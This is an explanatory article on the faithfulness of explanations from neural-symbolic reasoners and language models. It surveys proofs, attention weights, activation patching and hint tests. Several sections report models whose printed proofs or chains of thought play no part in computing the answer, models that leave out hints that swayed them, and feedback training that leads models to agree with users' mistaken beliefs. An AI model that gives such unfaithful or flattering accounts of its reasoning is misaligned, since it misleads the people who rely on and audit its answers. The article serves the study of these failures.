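# Faithful and unfaithful explanations from neural-symbolic reasoners

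## What neural-symbolic reasoners are and how they explain their answers

A neural-symbolic reasoner is a system that answers questions by combining neural networks with explicit facts, rules, programs or solvers. Neural networks learn from examples and handle messy input such as photographs and ordinary prose well, but people struggle to tell why a trained network gave a particular output. With rules and logic, anyone can inspect each step, but someone must first put the knowledge into an exact form. Researchers have been combining the two for decades, partly to build systems that can explain their answers. Many of these systems give an explanation with the answer, such as a highlighted sentence, a paragraph of reasoning, a set of rules or a full logical proof.

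Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful even if it is a valid proof, because a system can compute its answer one way and then print a proof that played no part in the computation. Some researchers try to build systems that give faithful explanations, and others test whether the explanations are faithful.

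### Networks, facts, rules and proofs

A neural network is a large arithmetical function built from units called neurons. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as computing y = σ(w·x), which means that it multiplies each number in a list x by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function σ. Some neurons take the outputs of others as inputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples with known answers. For a yes-or-no question, the final output is often a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the network's confidence in "yes". People call such systems black boxes because the weights are unlabelled and a large network can have billions of them.

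On the symbolic side, the smallest piece is a fact, a statement about particular things, such as "Erin is cold". A rule is an if-then statement that applies to anything meeting its conditions, such as "cold things are rough". Datalog, a logic language from database research, gives facts and rules an exact form. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, define a Datalog program as a finite set of rules, each with one conclusion and at least one condition. Here is a small example, with two facts and a program of two rules:

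```
cold(erin).
tall(erin).
rough(X) :- cold(X).
quiet(X) :- rough(X).
```

X stands for anything, and ":-" means "if", so the last two lines mean "cold things are rough" and "rough things are quiet".

Is Erin quiet? Software that runs Datalog can settle this by applying every rule to every known fact, adding whatever follows, and repeating until nothing new appears. The first round adds "Erin is rough", the second adds "Erin is quiet", and the third adds nothing. The answer is yes. A record of these steps, in order, with the premises and the conclusion of each, is a proof trace:

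1. Erin is cold, and cold things are rough. Therefore Erin is rough.
2. Erin is rough, and rough things are quiet. Therefore Erin is quiet.

The proof does not use the fact "Erin is tall". If the question had been whether Erin is kind, the software would have found no proof. The answer would then be "false" under a closed-world assumption, which treats anything the rules cannot prove as false, and "unknown" under an open-world assumption.

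The Erin question has one proof, but larger problems often have many. Calautti and colleagues give a program, also with two rules, in which one fact has infinitely many proofs. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, counted more than 3,000 proofs for some questions in a collection of short English puzzles much like the Erin question. A correct proof shows that a conclusion follows from the facts and rules, but not how the system reached it, or whether the system followed any of the possible proofs.

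A solver is a program that does this sort of work mechanically. It takes a problem in a formal language and works out what follows, or finds values that satisfy every condition at once. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that some solvers handle problems with millions of variables, which is far beyond what a person could do. A proof checker has the simpler job of confirming that each step of a finished proof is correct.

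Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can also work through a question in ordinary words before answering it. This reasoning text is called a chain of thought.

### One proof, two ways of reaching the answer

A network can answer questions like the one about Erin without a solver or visible steps. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained networks on sets of 100,000 such puzzles in simple English. The input was the facts, the rules and a statement, and the output was a single number, where anything above zero meant "true". Accuracy reached about 99%, and a network trained on puzzles of up to three steps still got 97.6% of the five-step puzzles right. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network reproduced the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was "reasoning".

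Now suppose a network has learned a much cruder rule from training examples in which things named Erin were usually quiet. A toy version has three inputs, each 1 or 0: whether the question is about Erin, whether the text describes its subject as cold, and whether the text describes its subject as tall. After training, the weights are 3, 0 and 0. If σ is the common choice 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted total, the network's confidence that Erin is quiet is σ(3), or about 0.95, so it answers "yes". A second network, trained on thousands of correct proofs, then prints the two steps shown above.

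The user gets the same answer and proof as from the Datalog program, and both steps of the proof are valid. But coldness had a weight of zero in the calculation.

The difference appears when the facts change. Without "Erin is cold", the Datalog program can no longer prove that Erin is quiet, but the network's confidence stays at 0.95. If the question is about Anne, who is also cold and tall, the program still answers "yes", but the network's confidence drops to 0.5, which is chance level.

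This example is artificial, but real systems do give correct answers with incorrect proofs. One version of ProofWriter, the network Tafjord and colleagues built, produces its answer and its whole proof in a single output. They warn that such proofs may not reflect steps the network would actually take. When they trained this version on puzzles of up to three steps and tested it on five-step ones, it got 72.9% of the answers right but only 27.4% of the proofs.

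This matters most to people who must act on an answer. Someone relying on the Erin network would conclude from the proof that it responds to coldness, and would trust its output for a cold stranger, when that output is worthless. Someone contesting the answer might bring evidence that Erin is warm, and the answer would not change. An engineer trying to fix a wrong answer might correct the rule "rough things are quiet" and find that nothing changes. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists regulatory compliance and eligibility for clinical trials among the areas where people must be able to audit and justify decisions. Ciatto and colleagues mention healthcare, finance and law, where people may be liable for a decision even if software suggested it. Marra and colleagues, however, consider explanations optional where people already have enough reason to trust a model, and see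 their value mainly in diagnosing failures, improving systems and judging when reliance is justified.

### Four kinds of system

Researchers classify neural-symbolic systems in several ways. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) follows the computer scientist Henry Kautz's taxonomy, which is based on how the neural and symbolic parts fit together. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, groups systems by method into rule mining, rule enforcement and program synthesis. For explanations, it is more useful to classify systems by where they use symbols, because this determines which part of the computation a user can inspect.

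| Kind of system | Where the symbols sit | What a user might see for the Erin question |
|---|---|---|
| Rules read off a trained network | In a description that someone produces after training | "If the name is Erin, then quiet" |
| Network that writes reasoning steps in words | In the network's output text | "Erin is cold, so she is rough, so she is quiet" |
| Network that translates the question for a solver | In the code that passes from network to solver | The four lines of Datalog and the solver's proof |
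| Network that recognises symbols in raw input, with fixed rules on top | Between the network and the rules | "Cold: 0.9", from a photograph of Erin, and then the two rules |

**Rules read off a trained network.** Ciatto and colleagues found 132 methods for extracting rules from trained networks, a task they call symbolic knowledge extraction. Some methods examine the network's weights, while others treat the network as a black box and only query it. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* takes the black-box approach. Its program, TREPAN, queries a network on many real and invented cases and builds a decision tree (a flowchart of simple tests) that imitates it. Across four data sets, the trees matched their networks' classifications on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik call this agreement fidelity. It compares only outputs, so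 a tree could score well while using different tests from the ones that matter inside the network. At their best, though, extracted rules can reveal what a polished proof would hide, such as the dependence on the name in the Erin case.

**Some networks write their reasoning steps in words.** These explanations are free text, ranging from loose prose to something close to a formal proof. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes current reasoning models as generating intermediate steps before a final answer. Because the steps come first, the answer can depend on them, but it doesn't have to. For networks that take text as input, an explanation can also highlight the sentences that the answer supposedly rests on. When Clark and colleagues tested whether their network could identify the facts behind its answers, it picked out exactly the right ones for over 70% of the questions.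 Highlighting tells the user less than a proof does because, as Tafjord and colleagues note, it doesn't show how the marked sentences led to the answer.

Some neural-symbolic reasoners use a neural network to translate a question for a solver. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a well-known example called Logic-LM. A language model turns the question into a formal problem, and a solver does the inference. If the solver cannot process the code, its error message goes back to the language model, which tries again. In some legal AI systems, a language model similarly turns a text into facts, and a logic engine applies the rules to them. The user can look at the code, the solver's result and, if the solver keeps a record, the proof. The solver's steps follow strictly from the code, but a neural network writes that code.

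Some neural-symbolic reasoners use a network to recognise symbols and then apply fixed rules to them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. From a camera image, a network outputs a confidence of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule gives "stop" with a probability of 0.92. The user can inspect both confidences and the rule that combined them. Marra and colleagues point out that such an explanation covers the symbolic calculation but not how the network arrived at 0.9.

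Some systems of this last type use their rules only during training, to penalize the network for outputs that break them. Semantic Loss, which Marconato and colleagues discuss, is one such method. Displaying the rules beside an answer would show the user what the designers wanted the network to respect, rather than what it computed.

### From rule extraction to language models with solvers

In much of the early work, researchers put expert rules into a network, trained it on data, and read improved rules back out, a cycle described in the survey *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for two problems in molecular biology, one of which was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The experts' rules classified only 50% of the promoter examples correctly.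 After training, Towell and Shavlik condensed a network of 3,000 links into a short list of rules that did at least as well as the network on new examples. Such methods did not work well on larger networks, and according to *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), interest in extraction declined until researchers began applying it to single modules or layers. Meanwhile, others extended logic to handle uncertainty. *CPUNeSy* (2026) mentions two systems from the 2000s: Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical statements, and ProbLog, which adds probabilities to logic programs. In 2018, DeepProbLog connected ProbLog to neural networks that recognise images.

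Ordinary language remained harder to handle. In 2020, Clark and colleagues wrote that few systems could reliably convert passages of several sentences into formal logic, and they skipped that step. Large language models have since made translation practical enough for systems like Logic-LM. In 2026, Marra and colleagues described solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers as central to the development of frontier models, which use them as tools when answering and learn from their results during training. Their examples include AlphaProof and language-model agents used with checkers for Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A proof that passes such a checker is valid regardless of how the network produced it.

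## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the computation behind an answer, with its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

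People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. They would need to know how the model works, and as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with those people wrote doesn't help either, because it rewards a model for sounding like a person.

### Validity and correct answers

Faithfulness is also separate from validity, which is whether each conclusion in a proof follows logically from its stated premises, and from whether the final answer is correct. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend testing traces for faithfulness and validity separately, since a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be wrong. The Erin example shows how these properties come apart:

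| System and explanation | Faithful? | Valid? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Erin network, with the two-step proof about coldness | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Erin network, with "The question is about Erin, and things named Erin are usually quiet" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Datalog program, with its own proof, after someone enters "Erin is cold" when she is in fact warm and noisy | Yes | Yes | No |

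The explanation in the middle row is bad reasoning, because "usually" leaves room for exceptions. But an engineer would want this one, since it shows that the network responds to a name. The table has no column for plausibility because plausibility can only be judged from people's reactions. Most people who didn't know the network's weights would probably prefer the proof about coldness.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered most to its answer, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the system is right 80% of the time. A user who accepts the answer when content words are highlighted, and reverses it when punctuation is, would be right every time, even though the highlights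 had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The example is extreme, but any link between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results, so Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as a measure of faithfulness.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Testers usually have no record of a model's true reasoning to compare an explanation with, so they rely on assumptions about that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions in the tests researchers were using, but did not argue that they are true.

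The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this holds, a tester can reject an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs, and can reject an explanation that leads to different answers from the model's. Fidelity, the agreement score that Craven and Shavlik computed for their decision trees, applies the second test. When the explanation is not itself a program, researchers have asked people to predict the model's answer from the input and the explanation.

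Models can reach the same answers in different ways. One Datalog engine might work forward from the facts until it reaches "Erin is quiet", while another works back from that statement to the facts. Trained networks can differ in this way too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that do arithmetic as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Networks with similar structures used different algorithms, and changing details such as a network's width could switch it from one to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, finds that both sorts of network carry out an approximate form of one procedure, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders. So whether two networks "reason in the same way" depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

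The prediction assumption says that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a tester can reject an explanation method that gives very different explanations for nearly identical inputs with the same output. One such case is enough to reject a method, but confirming that a method is faithful would require checking a huge number of inputs. The test is also hard to apply to text, because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount.

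This assumption can fail with ordinary rules. Suppose the Erin program had an extra rule, "tall things are quiet", and stopped at the first proof it found. If Erin is both cold and tall, the program might use the fact that she is cold to prove that she is quiet. If someone deletes "Erin is cold", the answer is still "yes", but the program now proves it from the fact that she is tall. A faithful explanation has to change too, so a tester who expected it to stay the same would wrongly reject it.

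The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It allows a tester to check whether highlighted words mattered by deleting them and seeing if the answer changes. Two widely used scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are based on such deletions. The assumption fails when parts of the input can substitute for each other or only work together. In the program with the extra rule, deleting either "Erin is cold" or "Erin is tall" alone doesn't change the answer, but deleting both does. A tester who deleted one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

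### The causal definition

Another approach is to define faithfulness by cause and effect, so that a trace is faithful only if it lies on the path from the question to the answer. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, work this out for self-driving systems that write down their reasoning before they choose a maneuver. In their strict version, the camera image can influence the driving only through the written trace. For a trace with one step, put in terms of questions and answers, the condition is:

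```
P(answer | do(trace = t), question) = P(answer | t)
```

Here "do" means that someone replaces the trace the system wrote with t. The equation means that the question can affect the answer only through the trace. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the trace, the car must turn right, even if staying in lane is correct for the road ahead.

The Datalog program behaves this way. If someone replaces "Erin is rough" with "Erin is smooth" before the last step, the program can no longer derive "Erin is quiet". Editing the proof printed for the Erin network would not change the network's answer.

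Reasoning that improves a system's performance doesn't necessarily meet the causal condition. Foutter and colleagues tested a driving model and a further-trained version of it on the same 200 scenes. The further training often improved the predicted path even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a system that meets the causal condition always produces traces consistent with the scene and the action. The converse is false, because a system can write a consistent trace but compute its action without using it.

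### Evidence from behavior and from inside the model

Testers gather behavioral evidence by changing a system's inputs and observing its outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A faithful model would pass, but so could a model that computes its answers and explanations by separate internal processes. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the tests. If changing a word shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. A tester can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence.

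Some behavioral tests are much more demanding than others. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models fill in a structured record, such as a grading checklist, and then give the final answer that the record implied. They measured how often the answer matched the model's own record, and how often it also matched after they edited the record. On three of the four datasets, the average rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on the second measure. The largest model's answer matched its own record of a running program in 74% of cases, but the model followed both the original and edited records in only 16%. Agreement between a trace and an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the trace.

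Editing a trace does not show what happens inside the network. Activation patching investigates this by recording the network's internal values, called activations, during one run and inserting them into another. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared the two methods on lookup puzzles built from invented words. For each step a model wrote, they knew what the final answer should become if that step had come out differently. With a model of about 4 billion weights, editing the written step produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, while patching the activations at that step did so in 76.9%. They conclude that behavioral scores, such as those from editing traces, overstate faithfulness and should be treated as upper bounds.

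Some of that gap may come from the patching itself. Patching the underlying fact in the question, which should determine the answer, produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. The signs of unfaithfulness were clearer in a smaller model. Its patching score fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones, so its written steps mattered less as the puzzles got harder. Both models are small by current standards, and the puzzles are artificial.

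Evidence from inside a model can mislead as well. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. These omissions don't show whether the computation behind the explanation used the expert's opinion, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals.

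In one model, Eftekharizadeh found an internal pattern that almost perfectly tracked which option the expert had named, and altering it had a large effect as the model began its explanation. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Without this control, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the explanation drew on the real cause of the answer.

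Even a genuine internal effect may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, on tasks including XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Incompatible algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, even under a strict causal test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a related problem in language models by altering groups of 12 neurons. In 28 cases, altering the whole group could change the model's answer, and in 17 of these, altering either of two non-overlapping parts of the group was enough. An experimenter who found only one of the parts might mistake it for the whole explanation.

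### Other meanings of "faithful"

Creswell and Shanahan use the word differently in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022). They call a system's reasoning faithful if its "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". In their system, one language model selects statements, and another draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question. A trace counts as valid if every selected statement comes from the given text or an earlier conclusion, and every conclusion follows from the selected statements. The Erin network could never be faithful by this standard, because its reasoning is illogical, but an explanation that exposed its reliance on the name would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

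In work on translation and summarization, a faithful text is one that keeps the meaning of its source. Lyu (2024) notes in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* that anyone can compare such a text with its source, whereas a model's true reasoning is usually unknown. Researchers who turn questions into logic or code also often use "faithful" to mean that the translation keeps the question's meaning. But a system could translate a question perfectly and then compute its answer without using the translation. From here on, "faithful" refers only to the match between an explanation and the computation that produced the answer, and a good translation is called "meaning-preserving".

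### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, instead of dividing explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it leaves things out and will diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. Anyone who searches long enough can find such an input, and researchers were regularly rejecting methods on this basis.

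Researchers can measure how faithfully a simple algorithm describes a network. They change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and count how often the two still give the same output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this score, interchange intervention accuracy, as a graded measure of faithfulness. At 100%, the algorithm describes the network exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that an algorithm with a lower score can still be faithful enough for a genuine explanation. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the right metric depends on the situation. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rival explanations, because several algorithms passed this test in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

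A yes-or-no verdict can also fail to distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied cases where a hint changed a model's answer but the chain of thought did not mention the hint. A common test counts all of these as unfaithful. For some models, though, other tests counted more than half of them as faithful, for example because replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeated answers. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts when it was a professor's opinion, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting. The omissions in the professor cases look more like incompleteness, though someone who reads only one such explanation still misses the hint.

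There is still a good case for a strict standard in some systems. Under the causal definition, the question either can or can't affect the answer without going through the trace. If a system passes only the trace to a solver, an engineer can check this by looking at how the parts connect. A high average score is also little help to someone whose own case is an exception, and different numerical measures often disagree. It makes sense to apply the strict standard to the connections between parts of a system, and to measure faithfulness by degree for what a neural network does inside one of those parts.

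### What people read into an explanation

Some researchers would rather build models that people can understand directly than explain opaque ones afterwards. In Lyu's example, a decision tree fails to flag a scam message, and an engineer can follow the tree and see that no step checks for "gift cards". Jacovi and Goldberg don't dispute that such designs can help, but warn that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". They cite attention weights, the numbers inside many language networks that determine how much each word contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on that use. Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to be tested in the same way as those produced by a separate process.

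Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examines a design that many researchers accepted as faithful. One network, the selector, highlights some of the words in a text. Another, the predictor, sees only those words and gives the answer. The highlighted words are provably all that the predictor used, but the selector sees the whole text and may already have determined the answer when it chose them.

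Their example is a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples to highlight more acceptable words. It highlights "disappointed" and sends that word to the predictor, which answers "negative". Someone reading the highlight would think the system had misjudged a mild complaint, when the word "Iran" had determined the answer.

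The selector could also encode the answer in the highlights, for instance by highlighting words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict three systems' decisions from only the positions of the highlights. On a news task with four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

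Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also require what they call aligned faithfulness, meaning that the causal story people read into an explanation must match what the system does. To meet this requirement, they reorder the steps so that the predictor first answers from the full text. The selector then highlights some words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The highlighted words are only evidence for a decision the system has already made, so the selector can no longer determine the answer.

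People may still read too much into a highlight that passes the check. Suppose the Erin network answers "yes" from the full text, and the selector highlights the sentence "Erin is cold". The network answers "yes" again from that sentence alone, so the highlight passes. But the network is responding to the name "Erin", while most readers would assume it is responding to the word "cold".

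## Why explanations given after or beside an answer can miss the computation

The proof in the Erin example was unfaithful because a second network wrote it. An explanation can also be unfaithful when the same network produces both the explanation and the answer, even if the reasoning comes first. Some causes lie in training, and others in how information moves through the system.

### What training rewards

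Developers usually train language models by scoring one output at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard objective for learning from examples:

```
maximize the sum of log p(y | x) over all training pairs (x, y)
```

Here x is an input, y is the desired output, and p is the probability the model gives to y. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each response the model generates, again one at a time.

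An explanation has implications for several inputs. "Erin is quiet because she is cold" implies that the answer could change if she were warm. To check this, a trainer would have to compare the explanation with the model's answers to related questions. The standard training objectives don't include this comparison, but Pres and colleagues propose adding it.

Training on human feedback can make the problem worse. Raters see the explanation but not the computation, so they can only reward explanations that look right to them. Pres and colleagues note that such training can lead a model to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

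Training on correct proofs doesn't solve this either. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PRover*, built a network that answers true-or-false questions about short English puzzles and outputs a proof with each answer. They trained it to minimize the sum of three errors:

```
L = L(answer) + L(facts and rules in the proof) + L(links between them)
```

Each term compares one of the network's outputs with the correct output in the training data, and none measures whether the answer depends on the proof. A network could reduce all three errors to zero and still compute its answers independently of its proofs.

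### The attention debate

In 2019, the fact that different computations can produce the same answer became the central issue in a dispute over attention weights.

In the networks at issue, each word t in a text has a list of numbers, h_t, called its hidden state. The attention weights α_t are positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network uses them to mix the hidden states:

```
h = α_1·h_1 + α_2·h_2 + ... + α_T·h_T
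```

The final layer computes the answer from h. Researchers would color the words of a text by their weights and treat the darkest ones as the reason for the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared these weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. Agreement averaged only 0.37 for movie reviews, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They then shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01.

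Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative movie review that calls the film a waste of time. The original attention weights emphasized the word "waste". When alternative weights emphasized "was" instead, the network gave the same score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Jain and Wallace argue that a user who sees "waste" highlighted therefore cannot conclude that the network answered "negative" because of that word.

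They suspect the cause is the type of network they mainly studied, which reads a text word by word in both directions. By the time the network applies attention, the hidden state for "was" can contain information about every other word in the review, including "waste". In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the agreement score for movie reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. It was unsurprising that they found some, since an average movie review has 179 words and they had to preserve only one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide one of several explanations, so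 finding another doesn't make it false.

They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets, accuracy barely fell, so attention hardly mattered there and those datasets could not settle the question.
- They retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records, the weights varied widely.
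- They trained a whole network to match the original's outputs while using different weights. This worked on several datasets, although the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier searches.
- They gave weights from each network to a simpler model that sees words one at a time, and measured how well it performed.

In the last test, the simpler model scored 0.905 out of 1 on movie reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. For diabetes, it scored 0.753, 0.404 and 0.503 respectively. But on a task about types of anemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

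These results show that trained attention weights usually contain useful information about which words matter for a task. But a word can be useful to the simpler model even if the original network didn't rely on it, so the test doesn't establish faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that their third test should worry anyone who wants attention to give the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

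*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) addresses part of the problem by removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the mixture h. If the first two of three words have identical hidden states, weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same mixture as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The method reduces both sets to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the two explanations become one. It does not help when different mixtures lead to the same answer, which Jain and Wallace's search allowed. It also cannot show which words contributed to each hidden state.

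### Explanations that start from the answer

A separate explainer often receives the answer as input and then has to find reasons that support it. If the network in the Erin example answered "yes" because of her name, an explainer with access to the facts and rules could still find the proof about coldness.

The order of writing can cause the same problem within one network. One version of ProofWriter works through a puzzle one conclusion at a time. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) points out that it writes each conclusion before the rule and facts that supposedly led to it. A language model writes from left to right, so premises written after a conclusion cannot have influenced it. The paper adds that the network sees every fact and rule in the puzzle and may use some that its proof leaves out.

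Creswell and Shanahan noticed a related failure in EntailmentWriter, a network trained to write proofs. On puzzles like the Erin one, its last step often helped answer the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected. Because the network was given the question, it could write a useful conclusion without deriving it from those statements.

Putting the reasoning first helps only if the model hasn't already settled on an answer when it starts to write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who read models' internal activations during reasoning and found that the models often committed to an answer early and then kept producing reasoning text.

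### Proofs and answers from one network

Saha and colleagues' PRover gives a proof with each answer but doesn't use the proof to compute the answer. RoBERTa, a language network, turns the puzzle and question into lists of numbers, including one list for the text as a whole. An answer module takes that list as input and outputs "true" or "false". Two other modules choose the facts and rules for the proof and predict the links between them, and an optimization program assembles a connected proof from their scores.

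On questions that needed five steps, PRover got 99.3% of the answers right but only 65.1% of the proofs. One wrong link made a whole proof count as wrong, and on average the network found six of the seven links in a five-step proof. Still, correct answers didn't require correct proofs. A version that Saha and colleagues trained without proof modules answered 99.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 99.3% for the full network. Tafjord and colleagues found that ProofWriter beat PRover by 9 percentage points on proofs, although both systems' answers were almost perfect.

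Saha and colleagues argue that PRover's proofs and answers are connected because when the proof was right, the answer was almost always right too. This is weak evidence on the main test, where nearly all the answers were right anyway. It is stronger evidence on puzzles about birds and electric circuits, which were not in the training data. The network got 86.5% of all answers right on these puzzles, but about 99.8% of those with a correct proof. However, all three modules take RoBERTa's output as input, so a puzzle that RoBERTa represents well should lead to both a better proof and a better answer.

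Learning to write proofs did affect the network's answers. When Saha and colleagues trained it only on questions that needed no inference, its accuracy on a test that included deeper questions was about 15 points higher than that of a network trained on answers alone. So training on proofs can improve a network's answers even if the proof it displays has no effect on them. Saha and colleagues suggest having the network predict the answer from the proof instead.

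A language model that writes its whole proof before its answer comes closer to this, because the answer can depend on the proof. But the model can still see the original question and context when it answers. Creswell and Shanahan trained a model with 7 billion weights, "Proof + Answer", to work this way. They compared it with their own system, Selection-Inference, which must answer from the conclusion of its reasoning without seeing the context.

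They tested both on school science questions and on puzzles like the Erin one. For the science questions, they replaced the relevant statements with those from another question. For the puzzles, they deleted the facts and left only the rules, so that no proof was possible.

| System | Science, right context | Science, wrong context | Puzzles, complete | Puzzles, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
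| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| Selection-Inference | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |

The puzzle results are more informative. Deleting the facts lowered Proof + Answer's accuracy by only about 4 points, leaving it above the 50% expected from guessing "true" or "false". Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the model matched the question to a rule's conclusion. For "Is Erin quiet?", the rule "rough things are quiet" would be enough to produce a "yes", even if nothing showed that Erin was rough.

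The 30% score on science questions is weaker evidence, because guessing among four options, as in the paper's printed example, would give 25%. Selection-Inference also has an advantage because it can answer "unknown", which lowers its score when the context is useless. Comparing the drops in score is fairer. Selection-Inference lost 63 points, compared with about 35 for Proof + Answer.

A model's answer could also depend on the context without depending on the proof, since the model could use the facts but ignore what it wrote about them. In another, more direct comparison, Creswell and Shanahan trained a model to write only the proof, and a second component answered the puzzle from the proof's last conclusion. This raised accuracy from 65.4% to 79.9%, which suggests that Proof + Answer made poor use of the proofs it could write. On five-step puzzles, though, the separate component did worse,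 at 44.6% against 60.4%, probably because more of the proofs ended before reaching an answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers have studied ordinary chains of thought mainly with two kinds of experiment. The first is the hint test, which Zaman and Srivastava examined. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

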